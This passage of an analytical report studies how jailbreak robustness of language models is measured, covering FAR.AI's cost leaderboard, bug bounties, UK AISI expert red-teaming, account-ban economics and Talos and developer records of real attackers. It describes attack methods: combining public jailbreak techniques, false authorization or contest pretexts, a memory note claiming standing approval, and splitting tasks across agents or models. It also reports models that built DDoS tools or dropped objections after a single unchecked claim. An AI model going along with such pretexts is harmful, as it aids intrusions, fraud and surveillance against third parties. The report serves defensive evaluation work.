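The attacker in the MLCommons test, who sends public jailbreaks one at a time, comes closest to the bored teenager from the earlier example. Multi-turn tests add a more persistent user who argues, rephrases and pretends to be someone else. These tactics take no expertise, and recent government tests suggest that they work, though recovered logs are needed to show whether real attackers use them. *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) describes four covert tests by the US Government Accountability Office, in which ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok refused the testers and later gave them information that the office judged viable for planning attacks. Four tests are too few to estimate a success rate, but a benchmark that stops at the first refusal would have counted those refusals as successes for the defense.

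These tests hardly cover the fraud gang. Some include fraud among their harms, but none measures how many scam letters a gang could produce before losing its accounts, or whether the letters would be better than those from an unguarded model. The tests also leave out attackers who split a task across accounts. Cisco's attackers split tasks, but within a single conversation.

The expert group is even further from anything in the table. Its members would study one defense for months, as in the adaptive attacks on published defenses, and look for a universal jailbreak. An average over hundreds of unrelated requests can't show whether they would find one. A 10% success rate might come from one method that unblocks a tenth of all requests, including everything about a particular weapon, or from hundreds of narrow tricks that each work once. The first would be far more useful to the group.

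## Expert red-teaming and attack costs on deployed systems

Anthropic aimed to make jailbreaks of Fable 5 either narrow or very expensive to produce, and to catch successful ones through monitoring, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. The company does not claim that the model can resist every jailbreak. It issued the statement in June 2026, after an export-control order took the model offline.

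To find out whether a developer has achieved this, testers have to attack the system that customers use, with its classifiers running, and record how many hours or dollars it takes to break it. The nonprofit FAR.AI has measured the cost in dollars, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the hours its experts spend, and Anthropic has offered members of the public money to try to break its system. All three have looked for universal jailbreaks, which a benchmark's one-attempt score can't reveal.

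### The price of a reliable jailbreak

In late June and July 2026, FAR.AI attacked the flagship models of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI through the companies' paid APIs. Each attack was a single message, sometimes with a scripted follow-up, and had to get past both the model's training and any filters the provider ran.

FAR.AI's simulated attacker builds jailbreaks by combining techniques. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, the team collected 67 techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories, forums and chat servers, and adapted most of them because providers tend to patch the exact wording of popular prompts. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. A program picked 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer chose another 500.

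A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 harmful requests in one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Half of the requests were for specific technical information, and outside experts had reviewed these to remove any with a plausible legitimate use. The other half were less technical but openly harmful. To save money, the team first tried each combination on eight requests per domain and kept it only if it worked on at least four. The remaining combinations then had to work on half of another 24 requests before the team ran the full set.

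A language model graded the answers for compliance, relevance and harmful detail. Compared with human labels on 600 responses, it wrongly flagged 2.3% of safe answers and missed 23.6% of successful jailbreaks, so the success counts are more likely to be too low than too high. False alarms matter much less here than in most benchmarks, because a grader that wrongly flags about 2% of safe answers is very unlikely to make a useless prompt appear to work on 54 of 72 requests. The grader didn't check whether the answers were correct, so the results don't show how much a successful attacker would gain.

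| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random search (of 1,000) | Universal jailbreaks, expert's choice (of 500) | Average spend per jailbreak found | Estimated cost of a first jailbreak, by domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 | $102 to $206, except biology |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 | $307 to $581, except biology |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found | Over $14,200 |

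FAR.AI also found no universal jailbreaks in two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The random search found none for biology in any of the four current flagship models.

The average spend is the cost of the random search divided by the number of jailbreaks it found. On Grok 4.5, the whole search cost about $3,700. Since an attacker may need only one jailbreak, FAR.AI also estimated the expected cost of finding the first:

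cost = *c* × [8 + *s* × (103 − 8)] × *n* × *r*.

Here *c* is the price of one attempt, *s* is the share of combinations that survive the eight-request screen, and *n* is the average number of combinations the attacker tries before one passes. Each survivor gets a fuller test of 103 attempts, enough to be reasonably sure it works reliably. The last term, *r*, raises the estimate when the successful combinations are near-copies, since ten versions of one trick are harder to find by chance than ten different tricks.

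Suppose an attempt costs 5 cents, one combination in ten survives the screen, and one in 50 is universal. The attacker makes 17.5 attempts per combination on average and spends about $44 in total, or $88 if *r* is 2. Skipping the screen and giving every combination the full test costs far more, about 5 to 11 times as much for Grok and Gemini in FAR.AI's estimates.

FAR.AI's main finding in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* is that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost under $300 to jailbreak. The average spend was under $300 for both, but the estimated cost of a first Gemini jailbreak is above $300 in every domain. The announcement also describes a $58 attack on Grok that worked in every domain, but the full report records no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology by either method. Neither discrepancy changes the ranking, which stayed the same under all the settings FAR.AI used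 in its cost formula.

The $14,200 figure for the two strongest models is a lower bound on the average cost of a successful attack, although FAR.AI treats it as the least an attacker would have to spend. After 1,000 straight failures, the success rate of a random combination is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence, so an attacker would have to try at least 333 combinations on average. If the true rate were 0.3%, about one attacker in four would succeed within the first 100 combinations, for less than a third of the cost.

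The bound also assumes that the attacker picks combinations at random. On Grok 4.5, 6.3% of the random combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of those the red-teamer chose. An attacker with similar experience would expect to test one or two combinations before finding one that worked. FAR.AI's prices leave out wages, accounts and the work of building the toolkit, so it recommends using them to compare models and not as absolute prices.

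FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to a model's replies because running them across so many prompts would have cost too much. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) included them in an automated test of 7,826 harmful goals, with a panel of three language models confirming each success. Disguising requests in fixed ways almost never worked, and most of the remaining successes came from searches that learned from earlier attempts. The study counted successes on single harmful goals, so it doesn't contradict FAR.AI's failure to find a universal jailbreak, but it suggests that FAR.AI tested Fable 5 with the kind of attack the model resists best.

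The leaderboard also does not account for false refusals. When FAR.AI sent its harmful requests without disguise, Fable 5's interface blocked all of them before the model began to answer. GPT-5.6 Sol's interface blocked most biology and cybersecurity requests but few others, and the model nearly always refused the rest. Fable 5's blocking is also broad, and Anthropic acknowledges that many users complained about it.

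FAR.AI promised to update the leaderboard as new models came out, but the July results appear to be its latest. They don't cover GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI describes as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, based partly on its internal and external testing.

### A minimum standard

FAR.AI used the same techniques to define a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. Version 1.0 requires that no known or easily discovered combination of these techniques can reliably get a system to help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro don't meet this standard.

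FAR.AI deliberately set a low standard because deciding how much robustness is enough would take a detailed model of the risks. It is much easier to say that a developer should at least match the defenses its competitors already use and have described publicly, such as classifiers that check inputs and outputs, monitors that read the model's reasoning, and probes of its internal activations. A system that fails is therefore easier to break than it needs to be, but FAR.AI explicitly says that a system that passes isn't necessarily secure.

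The standard assumes an attacker who collects public tricks, combines them and moves on when they fail. This attacker is more resourceful than the bored teenager in the earlier example but much less so than the expert group. As with any fixed test, a developer could pass by training specifically against the listed techniques, although the enormous number of combinations makes this harder.

The best argument for a shared minimum is that attackers can choose between providers. FAR.AI expects an attacker who is refused by one model to try several others. As in the earlier attack tree, if an attacker can get equally useful help from Grok 4.5 for $100, raising the cost of breaking Fable 5 to $14,000 does not prevent that harm. Fable 5's safeguards matter most for help that weaker models can't give.

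This advantage is temporary, because developers keep finding cheaper ways to build models with a given capability. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* calls the time before a dangerous capability becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer", which defenders can use to prepare. On that view, safeguards on the most capable models can be worthwhile even if attackers eventually get the same help elsewhere.

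### Bug bounties

In 2025 Anthropic ran a bug bounty on an early version of its Constitutional Classifiers, which protect its models against requests about weapons. Davies and colleagues report that participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats and could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Over seven days, four people got harmful answers to all eight target questions, but only one had a fully universal jailbreak.

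A $15,000 reward divided over all those hours comes to about $4 an hour. Participants presumably also cared about the challenge or their reputations, but a professional who needed the income could have earned more elsewhere. A bounty also can't attract people who want to keep a jailbreak secret, such as a criminal group that expects to earn more than $15,000 by using it.

Before releasing Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic ran another bounty, which produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. This result alone can't show that the safeguards had improved since 2025. If participants found universal jailbreaks at the 2025 rate of one per 3,700 hours, the expected number in 1,000 hours would be 0.27, and the chance of finding none would be *e*^(−0.27), or about 76%. This estimate is rough, because the 2025 rate is based on a single success and the two bounties had different participants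 and targets.

Anthropic reports that the US government, AISI, private organizations and its own staff together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5 before launch, and that no tester had found a universal jailbreak by June 12. But AISI had made progress toward one during a brief initial test, and Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find one.

Readers also learn little from the number of hours spent on testing unless they know what the testers were looking for. OpenAI reported about 5,000 hours of red-teaming on GPT-5 in 2025, yet according to SC Media, at least three groups claimed to have jailbroken it within a day of its release. One used a fictional story to get instructions for a Molotov cocktail in three messages. Such instructions provide hardly any uplift, and a model can be open to a narrow jailbreak like this one and still have strong defenses against requests about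 biological weapons. But the 5,000 hours don't measure how long GPT-5 could resist an attacker who would accept any forbidden output.

People who test models without an invitation take a risk that bounty participants don't. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, an AI Frontiers article co-written by FAR.AI's leader Adam Gleave, notes that trying to get harmful outputs violates developers' usage policies, and that legal protections for security researchers may not clearly cover jailbreaks. Some capable people will therefore never test these systems or will keep quiet about what they find. Gleave has an interest in easier disclosure, since FAR.AI tests models for many of the developers it ranks, but the problem he describes would tend to make systems look safer in public results than they are.

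### Hours of expert time

AISI's red team works with leading AI companies and poses as an attacker. Its testers have years of practice, far more than most attackers. By the time of the trends report, which covers models released up to October 2025, they had found a universal jailbreak in every system they tested. These jailbreaks reliably produced answers about as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

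The time needed to jailbreak a system had risen sharply for the best-defended requests. On one leading system, a tester needed only 10 minutes to find and use a publicly known weakness that made it answer questions about biological misuse. On another, released six months later, doing the same took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, and required a new universal jailbreak. UK AISI expects that a novice would take far longer to develop a similar attack.

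The comparison covers only two systems and one of the most heavily defended subjects, so it doesn't show that models in general became 40 times harder to break. In his talk on AISI's testing, Davies said that recent models from different providers took from about 30 minutes to five hours to jailbreak. AISI also found models much easier to jailbreak on other subjects, and some answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak.

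AISI attributes these differences mainly to how much work developers put into their safeguards, and found that a model's general ability was a poor predictor of its robustness. In data from a public contest, scores on a difficult science test explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. Greater ability can help an attacker if the model can interpret a language or code that a weaker monitoring model can't.

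The bored teenager would give up long before seven hours and probably couldn't invent a new attack anyway, but the well-funded expert group could finish the work in a day. The 10-minute attack used a weakness that was already public, so a teenager who found the same description could perhaps have used it almost as quickly as the expert. A measurement of expert time should therefore state whether the expert invented the method or looked it up.

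Tests of GPT-5.5 show how much results can depend on the testers. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had given them, including in long agentic tasks. When FAR.AI tested the same model around the start of July 2026, none of its 1,500 combinations was universal in any domain. OpenAI may have fixed the weakness in the meantime, but FAR.AI might well have missed it anyway, because it used prepared messages in a plain chat, while AISI's testers could invent new attacks. A reader who saw only FAR.AI's result might have concluded that GPT-5.5 had never had a universal jailbreak.

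AISI and FAR.AI measure different parts of an attacker's total cost. At a hypothetical wage of $150 an hour, seven hours of an expert's time would cost about $1,050, plus query fees. Neither organization's figures account for the consequences of getting caught, which a provider can make more severe without improving its classifiers.

### What bans add to the price

Providers don't charge much for a failed attempt, but they can close the account that made it. If an attacker sends *q* queries, a classifier flags a share *f* of them, and the provider bans an account after *B* flags, the attacker needs about

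accounts = *q* × *f* / *B*.

The table applies this to an invented example in which the classifier flags half of the queries and the provider bans an account after 50 flags. One attacker uses an automated search and the other writes prompts by hand. Each query costs a twentieth of a cent, and the account price is also invented.

| | Automated search | Hand-written attack |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 100,000 | 20 |
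| Flags | 50,000 | 10 |
| Accounts needed | 1,000 | 1 |
| Cost of queries | $50 | 1 cent |
| Cost of accounts at $5 each | $5,000 | $5 |
| Cost of accounts at $50 each | $50,000 | $50 |

Bans make the automated search at least 100 times as expensive, because accounts cost much more than queries. They don't stop the hand-written attack, because it finishes with 40 fewer flags than would trigger a ban.

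Rate limits make attacks that need many queries take longer. If each account can send 200 messages a day, an attacker with one account would need 500 days to send 100,000 queries, even if the provider never banned the account. An attacker with 1,000 accounts could finish in half a day. A rate limit on its own therefore mostly slows attackers who can't get more accounts.

Identity checks raise the price of each account, since an attacker has to steal or rent an identity. Providers can also combine the flags of accounts that share a payment card or device. If every ten of the attacker's accounts shared a card and the provider banned all ten after 50 flags in total, the same search would need 10,000 accounts instead of 1,000.

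Stricter rules also catch more legitimate users. If a biologist sends 100 messages a day and the classifier wrongly flags 5% of them, the biologist would reach 50 flags in ten days. Lowering the limit to ten flags would make the automated search five times as expensive, but the biologist would lose the account in two days. Providers can reduce the problem by having staff review flagged accounts or by exempting users whose work they have checked. Instead of banning accounts, they can also have the model refuse more requests from higher-risk ones, as OpenAI does. An attacker flagged early in a search would then face a model that refuses more requests than it did at the start.

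The automated attack that Davies and colleagues used on Anthropic's classifiers also broke GPT-5's input classifier, with about 800,000 queries that cost $210. Under the invented rule above, the attack would use up 8,000 accounts. At $5 each, the accounts would cost $40,000, nearly 200 times as much as the queries. The researchers acknowledge that repeated flags on standard accounts would probably have led to a ban.

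The attack also took skill. According to UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with help from its inventors. Anthropic had designed its classifiers to resist less skilled attackers with smaller budgets, so this attacker was outside their threat model. Both companies have since developed countermeasures. AISI doubts that better classifiers alone would be enough, and recommends monitoring for suspicious patterns across many requests.

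Such monitoring requires a provider to keep records. Anthropic now stores customer data from Fable 5 for 30 days to study and stop jailbreaks, a policy it says has hurt it with customers.

These measures make it expensive to find a jailbreak by trial and error on the provider's own service. An attacker can avoid much of that expense by practicing on a downloaded model, testing prompts on a provider that monitors less closely, or getting a finished jailbreak from someone else. If 1,000 people share the result of a $40,000 search, the cost is $40 per person. Wide sharing also makes the provider more likely to see the jailbreak and block it, so a group with one important target has reason to keep it private.

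Testers whose accounts are exempt from bans can still measure how much protection bans would give. They could record how many flags they triggered while searching for a jailbreak and how many they triggered when using the finished one. A provider could then work out how many accounts an ordinary attacker would have lost during the search, and whether anyone who obtained the finished prompt would come close to a ban.

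## What records of real misuse show about attackers

The attackers in all these tests were researchers, contractors or contest entrants, and none of them had a victim in mind. Evidence of how real attackers use language models comes from chat logs that security companies sometimes recover from attackers' computers, and from reports that AI developers publish on accounts they have banned. Most of the attackers in these records relied on plain language and a false story rather than the techniques in jailbreak papers.

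### Logs from attackers' computers

Coding assistants such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini store the user's prompts on the computer where they run. In August 2026 Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group, published a study that examined attackers' prompt records, configuration files and self-built software. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* reports that the attackers had exposed the files online through their own security mistakes. Some had used the models to write malicious software, others to run crimes on a larger scale, and many to look for vulnerabilities.

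Talos found that attackers usually just told the model they had permission, and the model complied. Many said they were in a capture-the-flag contest, where participants break into systems built for the purpose, or a bug bounty, where a company pays outsiders to find flaws in systems it lists. Talos found no sophisticated encoding. The table gives an example of each common method and what might have exposed it.

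| Method | Example from the logs | What might expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming to own the target | A Portuguese-speaking operator claimed to own sites, then attacked their passwords | Proof that the user controls the site |
| Calling the work a contest or bug bounty | A Chinese-speaking operator described break-ins at live camera services as a contest | The organizer's list of permitted targets |
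| Splitting the task | The Hephaestus toolkit divided an intrusion among more than a dozen AI agents | Records that link requests across sessions |
| Storing a standing approval | A fraudster, probably Russian-speaking, saved a note that all targets had prior approval | Treating the note as one more unverified claim |
| Neutral wording | The instructions in Hephaestus avoided openly hostile verbs | Checking what the commands actually do |

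The fraudster's note went into the model's long-term memory and applied to every later session, so the fraudster never had to repeat the argument. A test that starts a new chat for each attempt can't detect this weakness.

The cases Talos describes are more mixed than its conclusion that refusals accomplished little. One model refused to run an exploit against a live website without written authorization, and it recognized a fake personnel form as a way to steal passwords. Another asked a would-be bug hunter for the bounty program's web address and cited US computer crime law. But the operator whom the first model refused also got it to build a password-guessing program and run it in the background, where it tried about 1.9 million passwords without success. An attacker who can keep asking will benefit from such inconsistent safeguards.

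A single successful cover story can also get an AI assistant to do a lot of work. In two long sessions with the Chinese-speaking operator, the assistant carried out more than 4,200 actions, most of them commands it chose itself. A benchmark that counts successful messages would record very few jailbreaks in these sessions.

### What two operators could do

One attacker wanted tools for distributed denial-of-service attacks, which use many devices to flood a target with traffic. They said they were testing the protection on their own home network. The model built the tools after the attacker answered its questions about the target, even though the attacker's own questions showed little understanding of programming. The attacker soon came back to complain that devices weren't connecting properly. The devices turned out to be Android televisions, and the attacker seemed to control nearly 2,000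 of them.

The model then began to object and kept objecting while the attacker insisted that the devices were their own virtual machines. By then it had already delivered the basic software, but the attacker couldn't repair or improve it alone. Talos thinks the attacker could have started to make money from attacks only if the model had stopped refusing.

Another operator ran bulk email and knew the business well. Their system, built for tens of millions of addresses, found out which mailboxes still worked by sending real messages disguised as account or privacy updates from Tubely, an old social site. When the operator asked whether this was legal, the model responded that people on another company's customer list had never signed up for Tubely and that the plan was close to phishing. The operator replied that Tubely had once had about 50 million users.

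The model withdrew its objection because of that one claim. It even suggested an excuse the operator hadn't given, that the datasets named after other companies were only oddly labeled exports of Tubely's own users. But elsewhere in the logs, the operator described the same datasets as separate audiences. From 2009 to 2011, people also complained publicly that Tubely collected its users' address books and sent invitations to people who had never joined.

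This operator often gave instructions of only a few words and left the model to build everything, but their knowledge of email made a difference. They contributed several of the system's main ideas, and when a report showed that all 2,050 messages sent had been delivered, they realized it couldn't be right and told the model to find the fault. Even so, a signature that helps mail providers verify a sender failed for the whole recorded period, and Gmail began to limit the mail. Many of the faults came from the model's earlier changes.

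Talos concludes from such cases that an attacker's existing skill largely determines what they achieve with AI. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, found a much weaker connection in 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account from 0 to 100, based on the threat the person posed, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential harm. After they removed technical skill from the score, the correlation between skill and the remaining score was 0.28, so skill explained about 8% of the variation.

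Both findings could be right, because they measure different things. Talos looked at how well the attackers' software worked, while the Anthropic score measures how concerning the activity is, not whether an attack will succeed. A novice who asks for help inside a company's network might get a high score and still fail.

Skill in the harmful field also seems to matter more than skill at programming, and none of these attackers needed to be good at jailbreaking. Talos rates one French-speaking operator as a novice-to-intermediate developer but a somewhat better intruder. The operator used AI to turn public research on a flaw called React2Shell into an automated system for stealing passwords and keys. Its target list held 9,180 hosts, and the recovered files contain data from 54 of them. That is only 0.6%, but it took the operator little effort because the system did the searching.

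### An attacker who changed models

A Spanish-speaking attacker in the Talos study gave an AI agent the written persona of a criminal hacker and aimed it at small cryptocurrency apps that run inside the messaging service Telegram. The model refused to look for weaknesses, and the attacker spent a lot of time trying to persuade it. They then switched to an uncensored model, one without the usual training to refuse, which worked through the task quickly. In at least one case the agent copied an app's database, including records of more than 1,300 users and several hundred cryptocurrency wallets, and prepared a withdrawal.

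For the app's users, the refusal only delayed the theft, though a benchmark would count it as a success for the defense. The attacker had found an easier branch of the attack tree described earlier. Testers can check for this by giving the same task to an uncensored model and recording whether the guarded model would have added anything.

Developers report similar behavior. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says the company was increasingly disrupting attackers who appeared to use several models, and the 2026 report of the same name adds that they may use different models at different points in their work. Some attackers also use local models, which a developer can't take away. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a contractor used Claude to design and build a phone surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service, but the platform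 ran on local models. Banning the contractor's account ended Claude's help with the engineering but did not affect the platform.

Refusals can still be worthwhile when uncensored models exist, because some attackers want the best model. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking extortionist who attacked about thirty AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, all of which failed. The attacker probably would not have gone to that trouble if a free, downloadable model had worked just as well.

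### Who developers have caught

Developers' reports describe attackers ranging from lone criminals to intelligence services. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) includes romance scams and several covert influence operations. The company's October 2025 report describes an organized scam network, apparently in Cambodia. OpenAI says the network used AI to make its existing work more efficient and less prone to error. Google's reports give more space to groups linked to China, North Korea, Iran and Russia.

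Anthropic describes cases of misuse from December 2025 to August 2026. In one, a French-speaking activist working alone tracked 42 targets in and around European politics and broke into at least 14 of them. In another, criminals linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group stole more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider and got into airline systems holding tens of millions of passenger records. A Russian espionage operation that targeted more than 20 organizations, many in Ukraine, used AI agents to rebuild its malware whenever security products detected it. Anthropic warns that these notable cases don't represent typical misuse.

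These attackers' requests were often mundane. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that attackers most commonly use language models for research and troubleshooting, as other people do. Among the 832 accounts that Guru and colleagues studied, 67% sought help with developing malware and 65% with disguising files or code. Only 6.5% used the model to move between machines inside a victim's network, but those accounts had the highest average risk scores. About 80% used Claude Code, an agent that can run commands, so a test confined to a chat window would miss the way most of them worked.

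State groups used much the same stories as petty criminals. Google reports that Gemini refused to identify vulnerabilities on a system that an attacker had already compromised, then helped when the attacker claimed to be in a capture-the-flag exercise. The attacker used that story for several weeks to get help with phishing, exploits and hidden backdoors for web servers. iTnews' *State-sponsored threat actors abuse Gemini AI, Google says* links the attacker to China and reports that an Iranian group posed as university students. Another group that Google tracks told Gemini to act as a senior security auditor. There is no sign that these groups had to study their target's defenses for months, as the well-funded expert group in the earlier example did.

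According to *Threat Intelligence*, Anthropic finds misuse through detection tools, its enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public sources. It first identified a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from outside investigators. In most of these cases, the model had given substantial help before the account was closed. A group in northern Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software had test-fired a rocket by then. The test seems to have failed, and the group returned to Claude within hours to work out why.

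Stolen access makes account bans less effective, though the earlier calculations suggested that bans would be expensive for attackers. The French-speaking activist searched public software containers for API keys, the codes that let a program use a paid AI service, and rotated requests among them. The activist's requests were therefore mixed with those of the keys' owners, who paid for both. ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organizations. Google also describes automated systems that register new accounts and exploit free trials. In jailbreak threat models, the attacker usually owns the account. If the key was stolen from a hospital, closing the account cuts off the hospital's access, while the attacker can continue with another stolen key.

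Attackers also seem to be giving AI agents more independence. SiliconANGLE reports that in the second quarter of 2026, Google had not seen anyone use a fully autonomous attack pipeline on a real target. Anthropic describes multi-agent operations that ran for hours or days with little supervision, although people still chose the targets and reviewed the results. By November, Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) was reporting a shift to autonomous attacks. These accounts may differ partly because the companies use "autonomous" differently, but safeguards will increasingly have to judge requests written by an attacker's agent instead of a person.

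### Permission that a model can't check

In most of the benchmarks described earlier, a request is harmful whoever sends it. No one has a legitimate reason to ask how to release nerve gas in a station, for example, so a judge can grade the answer without knowing who asked. Much of the misuse in these logs involves requests that would be legitimate from the right person. A website's owner may test its passwords or pay someone else to do it, but an intruder might send the same prompt and need the same answer.

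One workspace in the Talos study seems to belong to a real bug hunter. It had a file listing the systems a bounty program had opened for testing, the ones the program had excluded, and the reward for each kind of flaw. The model helped document more than 40 findings. A criminal could copy that file, change the names and get the same help.

Whether a false claim of permission counts as a jailbreak depends on what the developer meant to withhold. If the developer's rules allow help with password testing only for people who have authorization, someone who gets that help by lying has broken the safeguard. But if the rules allow it for anyone who claims to have authorization, the model did what its developer intended, and the fault is in the rules. Nick Biasini of Cisco Talos told Axios that he had hoped for more protection, but that models are "in a tough spot" because they have to support people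 who test security for a living.

A statement that honest and dishonest users make equally often is no evidence of honesty. Suppose that one in ten people who ask for a password-testing tool is an attacker, and that 90% of both groups say they own the site. Among the people who say so, one in ten is still an attacker. By Bayes' rule, the claim changes the odds that a user is honest only by the ratio

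*P*(claim | honest) / *P*(claim | attacker),

which here is 1. A model that refuses before it hears the claim and helps afterward therefore has no good reason for the change.

A better test is harder for attackers to pass. Suppose the provider asks users to place a code on the website, which 90% of honest testers and 2% of attackers can do. Attackers would make up only about one in 400 of those who pass. One honest tester in ten would fail, perhaps because a client controls the site, and the provider would have to handle those cases another way. Anthropic sends some such requests through a program that verifies security professionals, as Guru and colleagues explain. Like the OpenAI program described earlier, this program can't stop a verified tester from attacking the wrong company.

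A model can catch some lies without any outside check. A contest pretext doesn't explain a request for phishing help, and a claim to be testing a home network is implausible when it involves 2,000 televisions. In the bulk-mail case, the conversation already contained evidence against the operator's story, but the model explained it away. A developer can test for this by planting contradictions in a conversation and checking whether the model detects them. That would be fairer than expecting the model to detect a perfectly consistent lie.

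In other cases, a request is harmful even if the user has permission to make it. Anthropic banned accounts linked to Chinese police and state security offices that used Claude to monitor dissidents. Claude refused one request for a weekly surveillance report, but after more prompting it produced guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for control. These users probably had official authority for the work, so verifying that they were police officers would not have protected the ten people named.

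Harmful and legitimate requests can also be hard to tell apart in software work. Two Iranian surveillance units got refusals when they asked for profiles or propaganda, but often got help with programs that collect the data. Code that reads a social media page looks much the same in a surveillance tool as in a marketing one.

### Splitting a harmful task

Decomposition exploits the same gap, since each piece of the task has an innocent use even if the whole doesn't. One case in the Anthropic report suggests that decomposition helps attackers. An attacker linked to Iran wanted malware and phishing pages, and Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests. Safeguards worked less consistently when the attacker split the work into small web-development jobs across later, shorter sessions. These jobs included imitation login windows, a page that appeared only to visitors in Iran and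 a program that installs other software.

Splitting a malicious task into harmless-looking pieces can make it more likely to get past a safeguard. Suppose a safeguard blocks 90% of openly malicious requests but only 2% of harmless-looking pieces. If the task takes 20 pieces and the safeguard judges each one independently, the chance that all of them get through is 0.98^20, or about 67%, compared with 10% for a single open request. Blocking one piece also does little to stop the attacker, who can reword it or write that part by hand.

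The Hephaestus toolkit has this division built in. Its operators wrote 15 playbooks, each for one stage of an intrusion, and assigned the work to specialized agents, none of which was given the full objective. Talos found that the toolkit had compromised a series of victims, mainly in Southeast Asia, and saw little or no sign of refusals.

Programmers often split work among agents, partly because models handle small jobs better than large ones. The Chinese-speaking hackers in another Anthropic case also did this, with a lead agent that divided up their reconnaissance and sent the parts to other agents. A monitor that flagged every divided task would therefore flag a lot of legitimate engineering. The monitor instead has to reassemble the pieces and judge what they are for, which is much harder if they arrive through different accounts.

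An attacker can also divide a task between models. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) tested this in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*. They paired a strong model that refuses malicious requests with a weaker one that is more willing to comply, so neither could reliably do the whole task alone. In some experiments, a person divided the work, giving the difficult but harmless parts to the strong model and the easy but malicious parts to the weak one. In others, the weak model wrote harmless tasks related to the goal, had the strong model solve them, and used the solutions to attempt the original task.

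The pairs of models produced vulnerable code, hacking scripts, explicit images and manipulative tweets much more often than either model did alone. The strong model never had to produce anything malicious, so a test of that model alone would have found nothing wrong.

This suggests a way to test for decomposition. The tester gives an attacker both the guarded model and an unguarded one, and compares the result with what the unguarded model achieves alone:

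uplift = *P*(success with both models) − *P*(success with the unguarded model).

If the difference is close to zero, the guarded model isn't helping attackers much, however many pieces of the task it completes. A large difference means it is helping them, even if its refusal rate is perfect. The developer might then block more of the pieces, but many of the people who send them will be ordinary users.

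Some tasks are harder to split into harmless pieces. In the Central African Republic, the influence operation asked Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the operator turned to claims from anonymous sources instead. Naming the victims was the purpose of the request, so the operator couldn't hide it in a harmless piece, but they could have written the accusations themselves and used the model for everything else.

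### The attackers who don't appear

These records describe only people who made a mistake or whom a provider detected. The attackers in the Talos study had left their files exposed, so careful attackers are less likely to appear in it. Anthropic had banned many other accounts, but Guru and colleagues chose their 832 because these had enough detail to classify the activity. Someone who used a model briefly or for one narrow purpose might not have left enough detail to be included.

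Uneven detection can badly distort a provider's records of how common each kind of attacker is. Suppose that 900 attackers use simple false stories and 100 use advanced jailbreaks, and that a provider detects 30% of the first group and 3% of the second. Its records will then contain 270 attackers with simple stories and three with advanced jailbreaks. Advanced attackers would seem to make up about 1% of the total, when their true share is 10%. No provider knows the real detection rates, so nobody can confidently correct for this.

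Changes over time are hard to interpret for the same reason. Guru and colleagues report that the share of accounts with medium or higher risk scores rose from 33% in the first half of their study year to 56% in the second. They take this as evidence that attackers are moving toward riskier activities, but acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise.

Failed attempts are also underrepresented. A person who asks for malware, gets a refusal and gives up leaves a short log that nobody has much reason to study. Long logs come mostly from people who found the model useful. The Talos study therefore can't show what share of malicious requests succeed, though it shows that simple stories often work. The refusal of nine in ten open requests is a rate, but it describes one attacker, whose case Anthropic chose because it was notable.

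The publishers of these reports have their own interests. Cisco sells security products, and Biasini advised companies not to trust the safeguards in models. AI developers choose which cases to disclose, and a report about accounts they caught shows their monitoring at work. Despite these different interests, Cisco, Google and Anthropic all describe attackers who got past a refusal with a simple story or a second attempt, and Google and Anthropic were reporting failures of their own models.

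The lack of sophisticated jailbreaks in the Talos logs is limited evidence of what the same people would do against better safeguards, because simpler methods were enough at the time. An attacker who can get malware by claiming to be in a contest has no reason to spend weeks on a universal jailbreak. The attacker who tricked Gemini tried a new story after one refusal and kept using it once it worked. If contest stories stopped working, some attackers would probably look for harder methods, some would switch models, as the Spanish-speaking hacker did, and others would give up.

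Anthropic found no misuse of its more heavily guarded Fable and Mythos models in these cases, apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities by training on its answers. The safeguards may have deterred attackers or sent them elsewhere. But attackers had little time to use Fable 5, which came out in June 2026 and went offline that same month, and the report's cases end in August. A few attackers could also have broken the safeguards without being detected.

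## Risk models for rare and catastrophic misuse

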